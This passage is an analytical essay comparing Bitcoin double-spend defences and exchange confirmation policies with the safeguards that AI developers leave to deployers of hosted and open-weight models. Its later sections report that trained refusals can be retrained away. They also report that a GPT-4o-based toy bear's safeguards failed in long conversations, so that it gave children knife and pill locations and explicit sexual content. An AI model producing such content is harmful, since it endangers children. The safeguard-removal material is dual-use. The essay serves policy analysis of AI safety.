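A short wait can be a reasonable choice, though the second premise treats it as an error. A café that hands over a coffee without waiting for confirmations risks the price of one coffee and keeps its queue moving. Unlike the miner, the café owner knows what is at stake.

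Hicks, Oglio and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Bitcoin?*, try to turn this kind of judgement into a formula. They use prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh losses, to estimate what risk of reversal someone would accept for a payment of a given size. They assume that people would accept even odds of losing one dollar. By their formula, the accepted risk falls to about one in 1,800 for 15 dollars and to less than one in a hundred quadrillion for 100 dollars, which is far stricter than any shopkeeper would require. Their analysis covers accidental forks, not deliberate theft. A different starting assumption would produce quite different depths, so it is hard to say that a recipient who waits for fewer blocks than a formula requires has made a mistake.

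Recipients do make genuine mistakes, but moving the burden to miners is only one remedy. Hicks and colleagues imagine "smart wallets" that would notify users when a payment is final. Sompolinsky and Zohar offer merchants a policy in which the required depth grows logarithmically with the chain's length, and prove that a merchant who follows it will, with high probability, never suffer a successful attack. A wallet could apply a rule like this automatically, giving recipients a safe confirmation depth by default and letting them override it if they wanted more speed.

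The third premise is too broad. Bitcoin users also have to keep their signing keys secret, and no redesign by miners could do that for them. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that security should not depend on users when their mistakes harm other people. This claim applies in part to confirmation depth, because a careless seller makes an attack more profitable, and the same attack may also rob careful sellers. Rosenfeld gives merchants a formula for the largest payment that is safe at a given depth, but advises them to stay below that amount, partly "to correct for the behavior of other merchants".

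### Whether miners would keep to the cap

The fourth premise relies on miners' self-interest. In the model, a miner who exceeds the cap risks losing the reward for one block. An attack that succeeds after six confirmations erases at least six public blocks, so most of the loss falls on other miners. The reward function does not include their loss.

With the 2023 figures and an attacker with 26 percent, the miner's own expected loss is only 3.0 percent of 6.41 BTC, or about 0.19 BTC. An attacker could cover that by attaching a slightly larger fee to the payment. Georghiades and colleagues expect attackers to offer high fees so that miners include their payments. Newman (2023) similarly argues that an attacker can bribe a small miner for much less than the damage the attack does to that miner, because the miner's actions barely change whether the attack succeeds. A large pool has more reason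 to be careful, because it probably mined several of the blocks that an attack would erase.

Miners may have other reasons to keep to the cap, such as protecting the price of the currency they earn. The paper says its model does not capture these. But as long as each miner decides separately, the cap is still a voluntary defence that depends on miners instead of recipients. It would become a fixed rule only if every node rejected blocks over the limit.

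Limiting the value of each block may also be a considerable burden. To deter an attacker with 30 percent of the mining power, miners in 2023 would have had to limit each block to about 350 BTC, less than half of what an average block carried, and the rest would have had to wait. A single payment of 1,000 BTC would not have fitted into any block, even if its recipient was willing to wait all day, although it would have been well within the safe value at twenty confirmations.

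Georghiades and colleagues agree that a permanently fixed cap would be unsatisfactory. They suggest fees proportional to the value of a payment, which would attract more mining and raise the safe value over time. In their simulation, a fee of 1.25 to 1.5 percent secures Bitcoin's 2023 traffic against an attacker with 30 percent of the mining power. On payments of 774.84 BTC per block, that comes to 9.7 to 11.6 BTC, or sixty to seventy times the fees users were paying. The people making payments would therefore bear most of the cost of sparing recipients the wait.

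### What a miner can see

To apply a cap, a miner has to know how much value a block transfers, and the chain does not record this directly. Someone who wants to pay 9 BTC from a 10 BTC coin has to spend the whole coin and send 1 BTC back to themselves as change. The data company Coin Metrics explains in *An important network value to transaction ratio caveat* that if both receiving addresses are new, nobody else can tell which output is the payment and which is the change. Glassnode, another data company, publishes an adjusted figure that leaves out only money that returns to an address that sent it.

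Estimates therefore vary widely. Coin Metrics found that its figures for Bitcoin were about five times those of blockchain.info, the provider that Georghiades and colleagues later used. If the 2023 blocks carried five times 774.84 BTC, the break-even share in their formula would be about 18 percent instead of 25.

To be safe, a miner could count every output toward the cap. YCharts' *Bitcoin Total Output Value Per Day* (2026) puts the total for 4 June 2026 at 1.021 million BTC, or roughly 7,100 BTC per block. A cap of 400 BTC would exclude about 94 percent of that, most of which is probably change and transfers between one person's addresses. The miner also has to assume a value for the attacker's share, which neither miners nor recipients can observe. As the table shows, raising that assumption from 25 to 40 percent cuts the cap from 810 to 98 BTC.

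A thief can also spread payments over several blocks. Suppose miners cap each block at 810 BTC because they expect an attacker with 25 percent of the mining power. The attacker fills two consecutive blocks with payments worth 1,620 BTC, and every seller waits for six confirmations. The secret branch has to win a race that is one block longer, and the break-even value for that race is about 1,340 BTC. The attack is therefore profitable even though neither block exceeds its cap. To prevent this, miners would have to lower the cap to about 670 BTC, which is less than the average block carried in 2023.

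The cap also would not free recipients from waiting for six blocks, though it would spare them from judging how many more are enough. Georghiades and colleagues calculate the cap for a depth "specified by the protocol", but Bitcoin's protocol specifies none. If sellers release their goods after one block instead of six, the safe value against an attacker with 25 percent of the mining power drops from 810 to about 17 BTC.

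### Changing the protocol instead

Aronoff and Ardis (2023), in *ADESS*, are more sceptical about waiting than Georghiades and colleagues are. They argue that Bitcoin's rules do not intrinsically deter double-spending at any confirmation depth. Suppose an attacker can rent as much computing power as all the honest miners use, at the same price. However long the recipient waits, the rewards on the attacker's branch cover the cost of mining it, so the only net expense is a little extra power at the end to get ahead. Stealing almost any sum would be worthwhile. Aronoff and Ardis attribute any protection from depth to outside circumstances, such as a shortage of mining machines.

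This is consistent with the table above, which assumes an attacker with well under half of the mining power. Aronoff and Ardis accept that waiting works against such an attacker. Their objection applies to an attacker who can match the honest miners. A cap on block value would not help much against that attacker either, because the break-even value is close to zero.

Aronoff and Ardis propose ADESS, which changes how nodes choose between branches. A thief has to hide the secret branch until the victim hands over the goods, so it always appears late. Under ADESS, each node records which branch was first to show a certain number of blocks, α, after the fork, and penalizes any rival branch by making its blocks count for less. If three penalized blocks count as two, a thief needs more than nine secret blocks to replace six public ones. Aronoff and Ardis prove that for a payment of any size, some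 penalty is high enough to make the attack unprofitable.

The proof assumes that the mining puzzle becomes harder after every block, so an attacker who has to mine faster than normal faces exponentially growing costs. But Bitcoin adjusts the puzzle's difficulty only every 2,016 blocks. Between adjustments, the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the branch, and block rewards can cover it.

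ADESS also has drawbacks that Bitcoin's present rule avoids. A node that was offline during the fork has no record of which branch came first, so it cannot determine which one to penalise. Aronoff and Ardis suggest that it could check which branch miners are working on. The network can also split permanently if some honest nodes fail to detect the moment when a penalised branch overtakes the other.

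ADESS comes closer to a fixed rule than the value cap does, because nodes would apply the penalty automatically. But it still relies on recipients to wait until the public branch has α blocks, because the penalty applies only from then on. Aronoff and Ardis assume that every recipient does so. They do not know the right value for α, and suggest starting with the six-block convention in the hope that recipients will settle on it. If a jeweller hands over the watch after two blocks, the thief can immediately publish a longer branch without penalty.

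## How recipients have used the protection in practice

Much of the evidence on whether recipients wait for too few blocks comes from cryptocurrency exchanges. An exchange credits a customer's deposit after a set number of confirmations. The customer can then trade the coins for a different currency and withdraw it, so a thief who later reverses the deposit leaves the exchange with the loss. Exchanges also publish how many confirmations they require.

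### What exchanges require

Coinbase treats a Bitcoin deposit as final after two confirmations. Gemini (*How long until my crypto deposit reaches my account*) and Bitvavo (*Confirmations when depositing crypto assets*) wait for three, Kraken (*Cryptocurrency deposit processing times*) waits for four, and Bitpanda (*Blockchain confirmations for irreversible transactions*) waits for six. HENI, a merchant, also waits for six (*How many confirmations are required for Crypto payment*).

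The table gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds at each of these depths, using Rosenfeld's exact calculation. It covers an attacker with 10 percent of the mining power and one with 26 percent, which is roughly the share of the largest pool in the 2026 snapshot.

| Recipient | Bitcoin confirmations | Risk at 10% | Risk at 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | 2 | 5.6% | 34% |
| Gemini, Bitvavo | 3 | 1.7% | 23% |
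| Kraken | 4 | 0.5% | 16% |
| Bitpanda, HENI | 6 | 0.06% | 8.2% |

Recipients keep the risk below 0.1 percent only if they wait for six blocks and face the weaker attacker. The Bitcoin Wiki still states that most exchanges require six or more. Coinbase once did too, but according to AMBCrypto's *Coinbase confirmation requirement changes for Bitcoin and Litecoin*, it cut the number to three, partly to "improve customer experience". It now requires two.

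Several large exchanges therefore choose badly by the standard of the probability tables. Yet *Double-Spend Counterattacks* found no known case between 2015 and February 2020 of anyone using mining power to double-spend on Bitcoin. An outsider would have struggled to get enough power, since the machines on offer at the rental market NiceHash at the end of that period could match only about 0.5 percent of Bitcoin's total. An existing pool could try, but most deposits would be too small to make the attack profitable. A miner with a tenth of the power would have to steal about 50 BTC to break even against two confirmations and about 450 BTC against four, according to Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's approximation, which is rough for an attacker of this size.

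For deposits larger than that, an exchange relies partly on knowing its customer. Most exchanges ask for a legal name and a tax number, so a thief risks prosecution. Bitfinex openly accepted proof of identity in place of some confirmations. In *Faster Deposits* (2016), it required three Bitcoin confirmations from unverified customers, two from verified ones and one from investors in the company. It advertised the shorter waits as a benefit to traders.

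Exchanges agree much less about smaller coins. Gemini waits for 24 Litecoin blocks, Bitpanda for 12 and Bitbuy for 6. Bitpanda requires fewer confirmations than Gemini for Dogecoin (6 against 60) but more for Zcash (130 against 24). These differences are hard to explain if each exchange applies the same formula to the same estimate of the attacker.

The main danger for a small coin is an attacker who brings in a majority of the mining power from outside. Bitcoin Cash uses the same mining machines as Bitcoin, and in February 2020 one of the larger Bitcoin pools could have supplied more than three times the mining power of the entire Bitcoin Cash network. Against such an attacker, Gemini's fifteen confirmations for Bitcoin Cash, a wait of two hours or more, only make an attack more expensive. Ethereum Classic (2023), a post on that coin's community website, therefore argues that exchanges should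 choose depths that give deposits the same dollar value of security on every network, and criticizes them for treating $81,000 and $3,000 of security as equivalent.

Payment companies choose the confirmation depth for many merchants. CryptoProcessing sets default depths for its clients, ranging from zero to six confirmations for Bitcoin Cash, and may ask for more when several blocks appear in quick succession. According to the Bitcoin Wiki, sellers may reasonably accept unconfirmed payments if their goods are cheap or if they can take back what the customer bought.

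Some published advice contains the "incorrect calculations" that worry Georghiades and colleagues. Spark, a payments vendor, lists 89 confirmations as enough for 99.9 percent certainty against an attacker with 40 percent of the mining power. That number comes from Nakamoto's approximation, and the exact number is 133. But an exchange that waits for two blocks isn't following either calculation, so correcting the error would probably not change its policy.

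### Who has lost money

Researchers can count double-spends on small coins because the attacks look different from accidental forks. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* reports that the Reorg Tracker, which monitored 20 proof-of-work coins between July 2019 and February 2020, recorded 18 attacks on four of them. On Litecoin Cash, accidental forks removed one or two blocks, while six attacks over four days removed between 40 and 100 blocks each. The Defiant cites a count by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of more than 40 reorganisations at least six blocks deep on small coins in 2019 and 2020. The six-block convention would have offered little protection on these networks.

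The 18 attacks together took about 240,000 dollars. Two of them took 30 dollars or less, which suggests that attacking some coins cost very little. Expanse, one of the four coins, was so small that NiceHash regularly offered 70 times its entire mining power for rent.

The paper also lists earlier attacks, which bring total known losses since 2018 to about $19.5 million. Two exchanges, Bittrex and Bitrue, account for 95 percent of that. Most of the other victims are unidentified, though the paper describes the Expanse victim as a suspected exchange. Specialist businesses therefore bore nearly all the known losses. They could set their own confirmation depths, whereas many victims of AI misuse have no say over the safeguards that failed to protect them.

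Thieves have taken far more cryptocurrency by other means. The same paper cites a Wall Street Journal count of more than $1.5 billion stolen between 2014 and 2018. For an exchange, protecting its signing keys has probably mattered more than the number of blocks it waits for.

### Bitcoin Gold

The largest known series of double-spends hit Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of Bitcoin, between 16 and 19 May 2018. The attackers had a majority of the coin's mining power. According to Fortune (2018), they deposited coins at an exchange, traded them, withdrew the proceeds, and then reversed the deposits. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* puts the loss at $17.5 million and names Bittrex as the victim.

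On 18 May, while the attacks were still going on, Bitcoin Gold's communications director told exchanges to "increase confirmations and carefully review large deposits". Against an attacker with a majority of the mining power, a longer wait would only have made the attack more expensive. Reviewing large deposits might have helped more, since an exchange can hold a suspicious payment for days without delaying everyone else.

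The developers then changed the coin's hash function so that attackers could no longer use machines built for the old one. Even so, in January 2020 attackers replaced about 15 Bitcoin Gold blocks on each of two occasions and double-spent some 70,000 dollars. Binance, a large exchange, required 12 confirmations at the time and raised the number to 20 afterwards. Nobody has identified the victim, but a reorganisation just longer than Binance's requirement is what one would expect from an attacker who had read it, since a majority attacker can use a published depth to work out how long to mine.

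Eight more reorganisations followed in February, involving about 120,000 dollars. In some, victims appear to have taken their money back by mining on the branch that had lost, and in one case attack and counterattack alternated for four moves. Bitcoin Gold's price rose after the January thefts, although it had fallen after those of 2018. Attackers' fear of destroying the currency's value, which Budish suggests may protect Bitcoin, is therefore an unreliable deterrent on small coins.

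### Ethereum Classic

Ethereum Classic split from Ethereum in 2016. On 5 January 2019, Coinbase detected a deep reorganisation of its chain that contained a double-spend. More double-spends followed over the next few days. FinTech Futures' *Ethereum Classic trading frozen due to double spend drama* reports that Coinbase's total for the double-spends rose from 88,500 to 219,500 ETC, worth about $1.1 million. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* lists Bitrue as the victim.

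Coinbase and Kraken stopped handling Ethereum Classic, which amounts to requiring an unlimited confirmation depth. According to SiliconANGLE's *Following attack, Coinbase and Kraken suspend Ethereum Classic trading* (2019), the official Ethereum Classic account at first denied an attack and suggested that a manufacturer was testing new mining machines. A recipient who waited for the project to confirm an attack would have reacted later than one watching the chain.

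Ethereum Classic suffered worse attacks in the summer of 2020. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase delays Ethereum Classic transactions after two 51% attacks* (2020) gives figures from the analysis firm Bitquery. On 31 July and 1 August, an attacker double-spent 807,260 ETC, worth $5.6 million, using mining power rented for about $192,000. Observers initially mistook the attack for a software error. A second attack on 6 August replaced 4,236 blocks, about 14 hours of the record, and double-spent another $1.68 million. The developers asked exchanges to wait much longer for confirmation, and Coinbase extended its wait to about two weeks.

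A rough calculation suggests that two weeks was a reasonable choice. The first theft brought in about 29 times the rental bill. Since a majority attacker's costs grow roughly in proportion to the length of the attack, the theft would have stopped being profitable if the attack had needed to last about 29 times as long. If the first attack was about as long as the second, the break-even length was 17 days. This estimate leaves out block rewards, which reduce the attacker's net cost. The rewards from the second attack were 14,200 ETC, worth about half of the first attack's rental bill.

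A sufficient depth may therefore have existed, but a customer who has to wait two weeks can hardly use the exchange to trade. Coinbase later shortened the wait. Omelchenko reports in *ETC Soars 50% in a Month as Community Presses Coinbase* that the exchange required up to 10,000 confirmations in 2021 and still required 3,000 in July 2025, a wait of 10 to 11 hours. A community group argued that 20 would now be enough, because the network's mining power had grown about 300-fold. One Coinbase help page lists 3,000 confirmations, but another, *Ethereum Classic and the Ethereum hard fork*, lists 20,000.

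Bitbuy credits the same coin after 372 confirmations, or about an hour. Neither 372 nor 3,000 confirmations would cover a repeat of the 4,236-block reorganisation, although the network is now much larger, so renting a majority of its mining power should be harder. The gap between the two requirements shows how much a recipient's choice depends on whether it is planning for a repeat of the last attack or for the attack it expects next. A recipient can also err by waiting too long.

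### Monero and Litecoin

Monero is a currency designed to hide who pays whom. In August 2025, the blockchain project Qubic directed its miners at Monero and announced a "51% takeover". The deepest reorganisation came in September, when the network dropped 18 blocks. Crypto News Australia's *Monero Jumps 7% Despite 18-Block Reorg and Security Concerns* reports that the affected stretch lasted about 43 minutes and that most observers blamed Qubic.

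The Defiant repeats the claim that Qubic had more than half of Monero's mining power. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, tested this claim by identifying Qubic's blocks, partly with keys that Qubic published each week. They found that Qubic mined 23 percent of all observed blocks on average, and 28 percent during ten periods when it was probably withholding blocks. Its share came close to or passed half in a few individual hours, but never over a whole day.

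An attacker with 28 percent of the hash rate has about a 0.7 percent chance of reversing 18 confirmations on a single attempt, by Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formula. Success becomes much more likely over weeks of repeated attempts, so an 18-block reorganisation does not prove that anyone held a majority.

Monero's usual wait is ten blocks, a default that most recipients would have had no reason to question. It was too short to protect all the affected payments, and the Monero Research Lab urged people to wait longer. A feasible depth would have worked. Against attackers with 25 to 30 percent of the mining power, the exact formula gives 20 to 32 blocks, or about 50 to 75 minutes at the block rate during those 43 minutes.

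The Defiant describes the harm to recipients as a delay, since 117 or 118 payments went back to the queue. Lee and Kim calculate that, during the withholding periods and the gaps after them, Qubic earned 4 percent fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly. They suggest that it may have wanted publicity for its own token. The economic formulas for a safe depth assume that an attacker wants to make money from the payments, so they would not predict this campaign.

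In April 2026, Litecoin lost 13 blocks for a different reason. The developers' *Litecoin MWEB Security Incident Postmortem* traces the incident to a bug in the coin's optional privacy layer. An attacker made a block that withdrew coins they did not have. Miners with updated software rejected it, but the software then froze on many of their machines. Other miners kept extending the bad branch until the updated ones could coordinate and overtake it.

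By then the attacker had swapped 11,000 LTC for 7.79 BTC through NEAR Intents, a service that exchanges coins between blockchains. The Litecoin payment disappeared with the bad branch, and NEAR Intents took the loss. A similar service, THORChain, lost 0.007 BTC.

A moderately longer wait would probably have prevented this too. The first invalid withdrawal was in the fourth of the 13 bad blocks, so if the 11,000 LTC came from one of these withdrawals, the payment never had more than ten confirmations. Bitpanda's requirement of twelve would then have been enough, but Bitbuy's six might not have been. The slow pace of the blocks was also a warning. Thirteen Litecoin blocks normally take little more than half an hour, but The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* (2026) reports that the fork lasted more than three hours. A service that paused when blocks slowed this much would have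 had time to notice the problem.

### Defences in shared software

After an attack, developers can also change the software that everyone runs, for example by adding a checkpoint, a block that they or other trusted parties declare permanent. Nodes then reject any branch that omits this block, however much work it contains, so no attacker can reverse payments in earlier blocks. But whoever issues checkpoints decides which version of the record is valid. This restores some of the central authority that Nakamoto wanted to avoid, and an error by the issuer or the theft of its key would affect the whole network.

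Litecoin's developers and mining pools used comparable powers in 2026. In March, a month before the April incident, someone exploited the same bug to create 85,034 LTC. The developers privately gave the pools software that blocked those coins from moving. After contacting the person responsible, they issued another version that allowed a single transaction returning the coins, less a reward of 850 LTC. No user lost money in March, but a small group had decided which coins people could spend and had kept the fix from the public to avoid alerting the attacker. In April the pools coordinated again to reject the bad block. The postmortem lists this reliance on improvised coordination among miners as a weakness.

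A victim of theft might want mining pools to reverse transactions. After a hacker stole about 40 million dollars in bitcoin from Binance in 2019, the exchange's chief executive considered asking large pools to rewrite the chain and return the money, but dropped the idea. If pools can reverse a theft on request, other recipients have to trust them not to reverse an honest payment.

Penalties for late-arriving branches leave more of the decision to individual nodes. Monero's contributors discussed such rules, which have a similar aim to ADESS, after Qubic's campaign. Lee and Kim think the rules could make withheld blocks less valuable, but warn that the rules depend on assumptions about how quickly honest blocks spread. A node with a slow connection may be unable to tell a withheld block from a delayed one.

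Monero users also tried to expose Qubic's secret blocks. They monitored its internal network, reconstructed blocks from the messages and sent them to Monero nodes before Qubic meant to release them. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages and later by leaving transactions out of the block templates it shared, so users could no longer rebuild complete blocks in time. Under another proposal, detective mining, honest pools would build on the attacker's hidden branch. Lee and Kim note that the missing transactions make this risky, and that miners may object to helping an attacker's chain grow.

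Payment software can set a safer depth without changing the network's rules. LND is a program for the Lightning Network, which lets two people make many payments to each other and record only the final balance on Bitcoin's chain. Bitcoin Optech (2026) reports that older versions deleted their record of a jointly closed payment channel after one confirmation. If a fork then removed the closing transaction, a dishonest partner could publish an outdated balance and take all of the channel's funds, because LND would no longer send the transaction that penalises this. The developer who described the flaw knew of no victims. The corrected version waits for at least six confirmations.

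LND's developers had mistakenly set the program to wait for only one block, which exposed everyone who ran it. The users at risk had not chosen this setting, and most had probably never heard of it. A single update could correct the mistake for all of them, although each operator still had to install it.

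## Safeguards that AI developers leave to deployers, and whether they are applied

Deployers of open-weight AI models have to add most protections themselves, just as LND's operators had to install the correction. Deployers of hosted models have less to do because the developer can apply many safeguards without their help.

### Who controls each safeguard

While building a model, developers filter its training data and train it to refuse harmful requests. For gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, OpenAI reused a filter from an earlier model to remove harmful content, especially content with hazardous biological knowledge, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then trained the models to refuse requests for illicit advice and to resist attempts to talk them out of refusing.

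The developer also trained its models to rank instructions by source, so that instructions from whoever runs the system outrank those from a user. On a hosted model, this lets a shop forbid a topic, and customers cannot easily undo the ban. But someone who runs their own copy of the model can write the instructions at every rank.

Other safeguards work while people are using the model. Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user. Identity checks establish who is asking. Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given period, which slows anyone who needs many attempts. Monitoring means looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, and account removal shuts out the people caught this way.

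| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Developer | Developer, before release |
| Trained refusals | Developer, who can retrain the model at any time | Developer, before release; anyone with the weights can remove them |
| Input and output filters | Developer and deployer | Deployer |
| Identity checks | Developer can check deployers; deployer can check users | Deployer can check users |
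| Rate limits | Developer can limit deployers; deployer can limit users | Deployer can limit users |
| Monitoring | Developer can watch all deployers' traffic; deployer can watch its own | Deployer can watch its own traffic |
| Account removal | Developer can cut off a deployer; deployer can cut off a user | Deployer can cut off a user |

If a deployer adds no safeguards, the developer's safeguards still operate on a hosted model, but an open-weight model has only those the developer built in before release.

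The safeguards in the right-hand column depend on a deployer who serves other people. Someone who downloads the weights to misuse them will not filter their own requests or close their own account. The only safeguards left against that person are the training-data filtering and the refusals, which can be removed.

### What developers ask of deployers

The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory, so anyone with a good laptop can be a deployer. OpenAI tells adopters in the model card that in some contexts they "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protection it builds into its hosted models. Adopters have to judge whether their own context is one of these. OpenAI called the document a model card instead of a system card because other organisations would build the systems around the models and make their own safety decisions.

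OpenAI also acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past the refusals, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. Before the release, it therefore retrained the larger model itself to be as dangerous as possible in biology and chemistry and in hacking. The retrained model did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy labels High. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to it.

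Like the proposed cap on the value of Bitcoin blocks, this approach does not rely on the person downstream to stop the attack. But OpenAI's test covered only severe risks, so it does not show that the models would be useless to a fraudster. Deployers worried about fraud still need their own safeguards.

OpenAI also gives deployers a filter, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, that they can run themselves. The deployer writes a policy, such as a description of what counts as a fake review. The filter checks whether a piece of content breaks the policy and outputs its reasoning. Deployers then choose "how, if at all," to use the result. This defence is user-dependent because it protects nobody until a deployer installs it, writes a sensible policy and acts on the output.

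Developers that host their models can require deployers to apply safeguards and threaten to cut off access for those that don't. OpenAI's usage policies require companies that deploy its models to "keep minors safe", according to NYPIRG's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), the annual toy-safety report of the US consumer group PIRG. OpenAI told PIRG that it offers companies tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not establish whether companies are required to use the tools, or whether they use them.

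Google has a stricter rule that forbids deployers from putting its AI into products meant for minors. But NYPIRG cites a Google case study that seems to describe the Gemini model supplying guardrails for Miko, a maker of children's robots.

Publishers of open-weight models have less leverage, and many state no rules. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the sharing site Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They looked at each model's licence and its card, the page where the publisher describes the model.

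| What the publisher provided | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy, listing forbidden uses | 106 | 21.2% |

Chae and colleagues left Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models out of the last figure because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. The Qwen family makes up another 19.2 percent of the models, so counting the policy would raise the share to about 40 percent. But a deployer who read only the card would not know the policy existed.

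The figure for safety fields probably overstates how much safety information publishers provide. Chae and colleagues find that many safety sections contain only a warning that a model may produce harmful content. These sections omit what the publisher tested, how the model failed and what kinds of pressure weakened its safeguards. A deployer who reads such a warning learns that some protection is missing but not which filter would provide it.

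Popular models are not better documented. Chae and colleagues counted governance-related words in each model card and found that the number of downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation. The publisher mattered far more. Meta and Google used many such words, and Qwen used few. The sample contained only heavily downloaded models, so popularity might matter more across the whole site. Counting words also doesn't show whether a card describes a careful test or repeats a stock phrase.

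Even a published policy may have little force. Meta includes its use policy in the Llama licence, while Google publishes a separate policy for Gemma and refers to it in the model cards. But 61.4 percent of the 500 models carry permissive licences borrowed from open-source software, which let people use the model for almost anything. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence often overrides a use policy published alongside it, and that US courts tend to doubt terms that people could find only by following a link. OpenAI released gpt-oss with both a permissive Apache licence and a usage policy.

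Enforcement would be difficult, since the publisher of an open-weight model usually cannot see what people do with it. Chae and colleagues would give the sites that host the models a larger role. A site could make people acknowledge the safety information before they download a model, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These steps would add some friction, although they would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

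These figures describe what publishers document. A deployer may add strong filters to a model that came without a policy, or ignore a policy that the publisher supplied.

### Four conditions for the Bitcoin structure

Four conditions describe the position of someone who receives a Bitcoin payment. The table shows whether a deployer who serves other people meets the same conditions.

| Condition | Bitcoin recipient | Deployer of a hosted model | Deployer of an open-weight model |
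|---|---|---|---|
| The protection is incomplete unless the downstream party acts | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The downstream party sets its level | Yes | Above the developer's minimum | Yes |
| The downstream party cannot see the attacker's strength | Yes | Yes, though the developer sees more | Yes |
| Skipping the protection saves time or money | Yes | Yes, for the deployer's own additions | Yes |

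A hosted model comes with refusals and often with the developer's filters and monitoring. These have gaps because the developer may not know what the deployer's product is for. A request for the names and job titles of everyone in a company's accounts department is routine in a sales tool, but in a homework helper it could be the start of a fraud. Deployers know what their product is for, but if they use an open-weight model, nothing screens the requests unless they install a filter.

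When an attacker runs an open-weight model alone, the condition fails for a different reason. The attacker is the only person downstream, so no one else can complete the protection.

Even a Bitcoin recipient who accepts unconfirmed payments benefits from the network's signature checks. Similarly, the deployer of a hosted model has minimum protections that it cannot switch off, and can choose how much to add.

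Deployers of an open-weight model can weaken the developer's safeguards by retraining the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and they may also weaken them by accident. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that people who modify a model can raise its risks unintentionally, for instance by improving an ability for a legitimate purpose that also helps someone cause harm.

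Deployers can see what users type and sometimes know who they are, but they cannot tell in advance how skilled or persistent a user will be. The developer of a hosted model can compare requests from many deployers and may notice a pattern that no single deployer could see. Deployers of open-weight models do not have this help.

A Bitcoin recipient who guesses the attacker's share of computing power can look up the chance of theft at any confirmation depth, but even if a deployer knew its attacker's skill, it would not know how well its safeguards would hold. Williams and colleagues note that those who modify a model may lack the access or information needed to identify the risks they have created. The original developer cannot identify all of these risks either, because it cannot predict every modification.

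Deployers can save time or money by skipping safeguards. Skipping a filter can also please customers, as it does when an exchange waits for fewer blocks. Running a second model on every message takes computing power and delays the reply. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for uses where the quality of the judgement matters more than speed. That excludes spoken conversation, which a pause of a few seconds spoils. Identity checks put off some customers, and monitoring needs staff to follow up on what it finds.

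A deployer that uses a hosted model can skip the safeguards left to it and still have the developer's protection, so skipping them is more tempting and less dangerous. The closest counterpart to the Bitcoin recipient is therefore a company that runs an open-weight model as a service for others.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

The case of FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, shows how dividing responsibility for safeguards between developer and deployer can fail with a hosted model. FoloToy sells Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that holds spoken conversations. In autumn 2025, the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner selected a different model on a website. OpenAI told PIRG that children under 13 may not use its models, but it let toymakers build products on them.

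PIRG bought Kumma and three other AI toys, one of which could not stay connected to the internet. Its researchers asked the other three toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to deflect questions about adult subjects or refer the child to a grown-up. Kumma, the least consistent, gave the likely locations of knives, pills and matches, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. In long conversations its safeguards broke down. After a researcher raised a sexual topic, the bear discussed it in explicit detail and brought up topics the researcher had not mentioned.

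The other toys did better, but not perfectly. Miko 3, a small robot, told researchers where to find matches when they had set the user's age to five. It usually retained nothing from one question to the next, which made its conversations less engaging but also less likely to drift. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, kept to clear limits even in long conversations.

Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its rocket may have used the same developer's technology as the bear. If so, the difference came largely from what the two toymakers added. But PIRG could not find out which models the rocket used, and a different model might also explain the difference.

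OpenAI had said publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. FoloToy could have allowed for this, for example by limiting conversation length. NYPIRG does not report whether FoloToy took any such steps, but any it did take were not enough.

Soon after the consumer group PIRG published its findings in November, FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and promised a safety audit. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports. It is unclear whether OpenAI's own monitoring had detected the bear before PIRG's report.

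After FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's models, AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the Kumma bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A developer that removes a deployer's account blocks access only to its own models, so the deployer can take the same product to a competitor.

FoloToy resumed sales after what it called a full week of review and testing, and announced stronger content moderation. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the bear's settings page then listed OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, but neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. When PIRG asked in 2026, OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not have, or it may have regained access through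 another account.

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that when PIRG retested Kumma a year later for its 2026 report, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Better filters or a better model might explain the improvement. Either way, a safer bear was possible, and FoloToy did not deliver one until an outsider embarrassed it.

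The case concerns a faulty product rather than misuse. A four-year-old who asks where the knives are does not intend harm, and nothing suggests that FoloToy wanted its bear to talk about sex. OpenAI's statement cited a rule against using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" minors, but a company can break that rule through carelessness.

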